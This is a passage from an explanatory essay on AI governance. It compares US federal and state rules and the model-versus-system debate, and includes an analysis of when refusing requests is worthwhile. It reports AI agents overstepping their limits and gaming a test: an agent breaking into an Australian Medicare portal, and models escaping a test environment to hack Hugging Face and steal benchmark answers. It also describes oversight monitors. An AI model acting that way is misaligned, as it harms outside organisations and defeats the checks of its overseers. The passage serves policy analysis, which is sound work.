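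Under this definition, what an agency does with an output matters more than what kind of model produced it. A federal agency that stopped benefits mainly because of a fraud score would be using high-impact AI. If it used the same score only to sort caseworkers' files, it might not be. The agency's own officials decide whether a use is high-impact, and they have some incentive to decide that it isn't.

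Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for high-impact uses. They must test the system before use in conditions that resemble the real ones, and write an impact assessment that covers its purpose, data and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. They must also monitor it for poor performance and adverse effects, train its operators, and keep human oversight. People affected by a decision should have access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and the agency should seek feedback from users and the public. If a system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

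This is the closest that current rules come to a system review. It includes the appeals and the off switch that the benefits agency lacked, and it requires someone to look for adverse effects once the system is in use. But the memorandum does not specify which effects to count, so an agency could monitor complaints and error rates and never survey the people who did not complain. A colleague who did not work on the system can do the independent review in the impact assessment. NIST AI 800-4, the government's report on the difficulties of monitoring, could help an agency do better, but it creates no obligations.

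### State laws on frontier developers

The newest American laws are state laws that apply to the companies building the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

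New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

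These laws go beyond validation metrics by requiring companies to have procedures for managing danger and, in Illinois, to have outsiders check them. But they are about disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. If the benefits agency stopped the payments of all 4,950 wrongly flagged households and each suffered €1,900 of damage, the total would be about €9.4 million, or about 1% of the financial threshold. Wrongly stopping payments is also not one of the kinds of incident the definition covers.

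Even an incident that alarms a government may not count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. The law was in force in June 2026, when OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal. Most of the law's categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe. On the published facts, the breach probably fits none of them. If it had, the law would have required OpenAI to notify California's emergency services office, but not the Australian agency that ran the portal.

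A deployer has no duties under any of the three laws unless it is also a frontier developer. A company that puts a frontier model into a recruitment tool or a benefits chatbot is still subject to any other laws that cover its business, and it may be liable to someone it harms, as Air Canada was.

### The rules side by side

The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. The fourth column concerns people outside the organisation, such as customers, claimants and the public. A rule can require an organisation to predict or report harm to them without requiring it to measure how they fare.

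| Rule | Who is bound | What is reviewed | Must effects on outsiders be measured? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets | Model and the bank's use of it | No | Current, but not enforceable in itself |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Model | Only systemic risks, for the most advanced models | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | System and parts of its use | Partly: harm forecast by some deployers, serious incidents reported | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
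| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | System and its use | Yes, but the agency chooses the measures | Minimum practices due since April 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Company and its models | Only catastrophic risks and critical incidents | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Company and its models | Only severe risks and critical incidents | From January 2027 |
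| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Company, with an outside audit | No general duty to measure everyday harm | From January 2027, audits from 2028 |

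## When is the model the right thing to govern?

The state laws on frontier developers impose duties on the companies that build models rather than the organisations that use them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think much of AI safety policy wrongly focuses on models. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

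Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. To be sure of refusing phishing requests, a model would have to refuse to write ordinary work emails. Disinformation is similar, because a campaign can ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context itself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

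In both cases the model lacks the information that separates a good use from a bad one, and the attacker can withhold it. The benefits agency's fraud model also lacks this kind of information, since none of its inputs records whether a flag stops a payment.

The essay makes four recommendations:

- Put defences against misuse mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the email.
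- Assess marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. With colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor found that the marginal risk of open models was low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically but substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent.
- Use red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. It cannot show that nobody will misuse the model.
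- Have third parties lead the red teaming. A developer that built a powerful attack tool from its own model would have to admit that it was releasing something dangerous, so it has a reason not to try.

### The limits of the argument

The essay's title is broader than its argument, which is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to many other failures, such as bias and accidents. They exclude over-reliance on flawed legal or medical advice, and say that studying models makes sense for understanding it. Most of the harms at the benefits agency and in hospitals involve no misuse, so the essay only indirectly supports reviewing the systems there.

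Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions within misuse. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, and a model should refuse to produce them. The essay originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person consented. Narayanan and Kapoor now say that refusing to make any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off, but refusing to write any emails is not.

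The trade-off can be written in the same way as the agency's threshold for flagging claims. Suppose that a share *p* of identical-looking requests are malicious, that refusing an honest request costs *c*, and that answering a malicious one does damage *m*, of which a refusal would prevent a share *d*. Refusing is worthwhile if

*dpm* > (1 − *p*)*c*

If one in 1,000 requests for a work email is for phishing and a refusal would prevent all the damage, refusing is right only if *m* is more than 999 times *c*. If attackers can usually get the email elsewhere, so that *d* is only 10%, *m* must be more than 9,990 times *c*. For a request that could help someone make a pathogen more contagious, *m* might be many millions of times *c*, so refusing could be right even if nearly everyone who asks is an honest researcher. Missing context is therefore a weaker objection to model-level control when the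 worst use is catastrophic.

A developer can also obtain some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking who users are, for example by verifying that they work at a known institution, because an employer is harder to fake than a reason for a request. Anthropic uses this kind of control when it restricts Mythos to vetted users. Such controls leave the weights unchanged, but only an organisation that controls access to the model can apply them.

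### The case for controlling the model

Cullen O'Keefe replied to the essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agrees with a number of its points but says it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its deployment. Choosing well takes skill, and he thinks blanket statements that rule out either level are unhelpful. The question then becomes where someone can best prevent a harm rather than where it arises, since a harm that depends entirely on how people use a model can still be easiest to prevent in the model.

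The model will probably often be the right thing to govern, because one developer may supply thousands of deployers, many of which cannot test a model properly or know little about how it was built. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a model with a fault. The developer might spend 2,000 hours correcting it. Separate workarounds, at 40 hours each, would take 40,000 hours if every organisation made one, and some never would.

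Defects in a shared model also carry over into every product built on it. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject about one good applicant in 8,000. If they all use the same model in the same way, all three reject one in 20. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so none of them would notice the difference from its own records.

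The case is stronger still for models whose weights anyone can download, because no government or developer can recall copies that people run on their own computers. A developer can quickly switch off a model that it hosts. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. According to LBC, it asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

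*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) divides the ways of limiting what a model can do into three layers: its training data, its weights, and the system around it. People who download a model can leave out the system layer, including any filters on inputs and outputs. The developer of an open model therefore has to rely mainly on the training data and the weights, and get them right before release.

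Some capabilities are also dangerous in nearly any setting. A company that wants a customer service chatbot loses nothing if the model can't attack a power grid, and neither do its customers. The developer can test for such a capability once, whereas a deployer may not think to look for it.

Finally, when a developer uses a model internally, there is no outside deployer to check it. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the public learned in July 2026 that a group of OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark. Like the agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal, these models harmed an organisation that had not chosen to use them. A rule that applied only when a company sold a model or put it into a product would not have covered either incident.

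But a failure inside the developer's company may have causes besides the model. *AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight through which it acts. The attack on Hugging Face probably involved both, because the models pursued a test score by forbidden means and the test environment failed to contain them.

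OpenAI has changed both its models and the system around them to address unwanted actions by models in internal use. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained them to remember better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole task instead of one action at a time, and can pause the work and alert the user. The strongest conclusion from these cases is that somebody has to govern the developer, which controls both the model and the system around it.

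### Upstream and downstream safety

Three safety engineers at the University of York try to connect the two levels in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025). "Downstream" safety is the traditional work of assessing a product where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it touches frail people, but if the same robot is used in a factory, the most important control may be a way to disable it before maintenance. "Upstream" safety is the newer work of testing general-purpose models for capabilities, such as helping to make a bioweapon, without assuming a particular product.

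Engineers have tried before to approve components without knowing the final product, and McDermid and colleagues found it difficult. Their example is a flat electric motor for cars, which a manufacturer might fit to each wheel, to each front wheel and the rear axle, or only at the back. Analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

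Test results are also hard to interpret without knowing what the model will be used for. Safety engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, while in some tests, attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards have succeeded tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues point out that whether such a high rate is acceptable depends on what the model can affect.

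McDermid and colleagues still want upstream work, partly because its results can inform the downstream analysis. For example, if a developer reported that a model does worse when conditions differ from its training data, a carmaker would ask whether a change from French to German road signs, or from American to British roads, could put its car on an unsafe path. The researchers call this use of general failure types speculative and say it needs more research.

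Two ideas from safety engineering support governing the model itself. In a common mode failure, several parts fail in the same way at the same time, as when an AI model guards another and makes the same mistakes. A "particular risk" is a single failure with far-reaching consequences, such as an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the power, hydraulic and fuel lines. McDermid and colleagues class the most dangerous AI capabilities as particular risks.

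Under this proposal, a maritime authority would assess a model that plans ships' voyages, because the authority understands shipping. A national AI regulator would advise the maritime authority on the model and examine risks that cross sectors, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing at once. The two regulators would need to share their findings.

### Starting from the harm

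*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, leans further towards governing the system. It finds many criticisms of model-centred rules compelling but does not try to settle the debate. It proposes that policymakers start with a harm, work out which people, organisations and technology combine to produce it, and then choose where to intervene. Without that analysis, reducing the hazard from one component may do little to reduce the harm. The paper notes that the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system after Hurricane Katrina, although hollowed-out public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths.

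The paper applies this approach to sexual images that people make or share without the subject's consent. Several organisations can act at different points:

| Point of intervention | Who can act | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies that compile datasets | Remove known abusive images before any developer uses them |
| Model | AI developers | Test whether the model produces such images and block them |
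| Distribution | Websites and search engines | Remove or delist images when a victim reports them |
| Money | Payment companies | Refuse to serve businesses that sell the images |

Some of the best places to intervene are therefore in the data or the model. If a company removes an abusive image from a dataset, no model later trained on that dataset will learn from the image. The paper also acknowledges research suggesting that changes to training data can be highly effective against some harms from open models. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) likewise criticises governance that infers the safety of a system from the security of its model, but argues that regulators should start even earlier, with rules on which data developers may accumulate and use for training.

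An AI developer can block an image, but that ability gives it no special authority to define abuse. The Knight Institute's paper recommends involving charities that work with victims, because they have relevant expertise and are independent of the AI industry. It also recommends that deployers assess the harms of their own uses rather than every risk a model might pose, which would make the work more manageable for a small council.

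Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, criticises a proposal for licensed private organisations to verify whole AI systems. The companies under review would pay the verifiers, creating a conflict of interest as with credit-rating agencies, and the verifiers would need strong legal powers to obtain information. Stout would rather control access to specific dangerous capabilities. That is a reasonable response to misuse, but it would not help a household whose payment is late because an agency has too few caseworkers.

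### Capabilities gained outside the model

Rules that apply only to models usually assume that a model's abilities depend on the data and computing power used to train it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this assumption is becoming less reliable and describes three kinds of improvement that leave the base model unchanged.

| Source of improvement | What changes | Example |
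|---|---|---|
| Inference | The model uses more computing power to answer | With a new method, a small Qwen model performed as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini |
| Systems | Someone adds tools, instructions or other agents | Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software flaw |
| Assets | Someone supplies restricted data, expertise or equipment | A government combines a model with its own classified data |

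Longer reasoning, new tools and new data can each undermine a test that the developer ran before release. A law that applies above a certain amount of training computation may not cover a smaller model that matches a larger one by reasoning for longer. The developer can try many sets of tools, but not all the ones that customers or attackers will build later. Goemans and colleagues mention, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex hacking system around Claude Code in the autumn of 2025. The developer may also never see the classified data that a government uses with the model.

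They recommend additional rules for the companies that build models, the most capable systems built on those models, the way agents act and interact, and the cloud services that run them. They would not ask every app to undergo the same tests as frontier models, because most apps add little to a model's capabilities. They also admit that regulators would struggle to identify which of many products matter, and that cloud monitoring could conflict with privacy law.

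Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that a weak model stays weak whatever tools it gets. Big Sleep and other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, so the model may still be the best point of control. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability by adding tools. They conclude that model-level governance should be "complemented rather than replaced". Nine of the paper's 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, which might welcome rules that share its responsibilities with others, but the examples support the argument regardless.

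### Evidence from more capable models

The phishing example assumes a model that writes a single email. An agent can now research the target, write the email and build the web page behind the link, so it has much more of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor said was missing. A developer can train the agent to refuse such a job, or run a monitor that stops it. Attackers can respond by dividing the work among several models so that none receives the whole plan. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, says sophisticated attackers were already combining multiple models before Fable or Mythos existed. The argument about missing context is weaker than it was in 2024 for attackers who give one agent the whole job, but it still applies to those who divide the work.

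The events of June 2026 also support both sides. Withdrawing Fable and Mythos was faster and more complete than anything a group of deployers could have done. But it took the models away from everyone, including people who used them to defend computer systems. SANS quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who had read the research behind the order and said the behaviour at issue was the "find, fix, and test" loop that defenders run every day. The government lifted the controls after 18 days. According to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, the commerce secretary said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Detecting and reporting misuse requires monitoring the model in use, so even this blunt model-level measure led partly to system governance.

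In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restricting access to advanced models gains a few months at most, because open models soon catch up, and that society should work on becoming more resilient. Against cyberattacks, that means finding and repairing flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids. Earlier tools that found software flaws far faster than people could were freely available, and defenders came to rely on them. Against biological attacks, resilience includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

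They concede that restrictions may help in the short run and that the transition will not be smooth. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If a hospital needs a year to replace vulnerable software and starts work when a developer first finds the danger, a six-month delay halves the time it is exposed. If the hospital does nothing until the open model appears, the delay does not shorten that time. So the value of controlling the model depends on what other organisations do with the extra time.

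Developers, too, rely on more than the model. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, describes protections in both models and the systems around them, and documents the known limits of each.

### Choosing a level

A reviewer can start by asking whether the hazard comes from the model or from its use. One test is to imagine keeping the model and changing how it is used. At the benefits agency, giving flagged claims a second look instead of stopping payments removes most of the harm, so the procedure is an obvious place to act. The reviewer can also imagine a different model in the same use. A version of GPT-4o that flattered people less would have been safer for users with the same app and the same habits. Sometimes either change would work, and the choice then depends on other considerations.

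Whether the model is the right thing to govern depends partly on who has the necessary information. A developer knows what it trained a model to predict, while a deployer knows how long people wait for a decision. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that there may be no party that can see the whole of a long supply chain, so a rule may have to make the parties share information before it can sensibly assign responsibility.

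Whether to govern the model also depends on cost. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the legal principle of the "least cost avoider", which places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. The calculation should include what honest users lose. For example, a developer could easily make its model refuse to write emails, but its customers would lose a great deal.

Waiting for monitoring to detect a harm is a poor plan if the harm is irreversible. An agency can pay a late benefit with compensation, but nobody can undo a death or recall published model weights. Irreversible harms justify action before release and usually more than one safeguard, preferably ones that don't share a weakness.

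The table applies these criteria to several cases.

| Harm | Where the hazard arises | Who knows most | Who can act most cheaply | Reversible? | Where to act first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backlog delays honest households' payments | Agency's procedure | Agency | Agency | Late payment yes, eviction often not | System |
| A health model predicts cost instead of need | Model's target, for this use | Developer and health system together | Developer | Partly | Model, checked against its use |
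| A chatbot flatters its users | Model's training | Developer | Developer | Often | Model |
| A phishing email reaches an employee | Link or attachment | Email provider | Email provider | Sometimes | Email system |
| An open model helps someone make a pathogen | Model and access to materials | Developer and laboratory suppliers | Developer before release, suppliers afterwards | No | Model and supply of materials |
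| An agent escapes from its developer's test | Model and test environment | Developer | Developer | Sometimes | Both, with an outside check |

The criteria can also point to different organisations. When an agency stops payments without checking the flags, the hazard arises in the agency's procedure and the agency knows most about it. But the supplier might prevent the harm more easily for all its customers by selling the fraud model only as part of software that sends every flag to a caseworker. Even then, an agency could tell its caseworkers to approve every flag, and the supplier would probably never find out.
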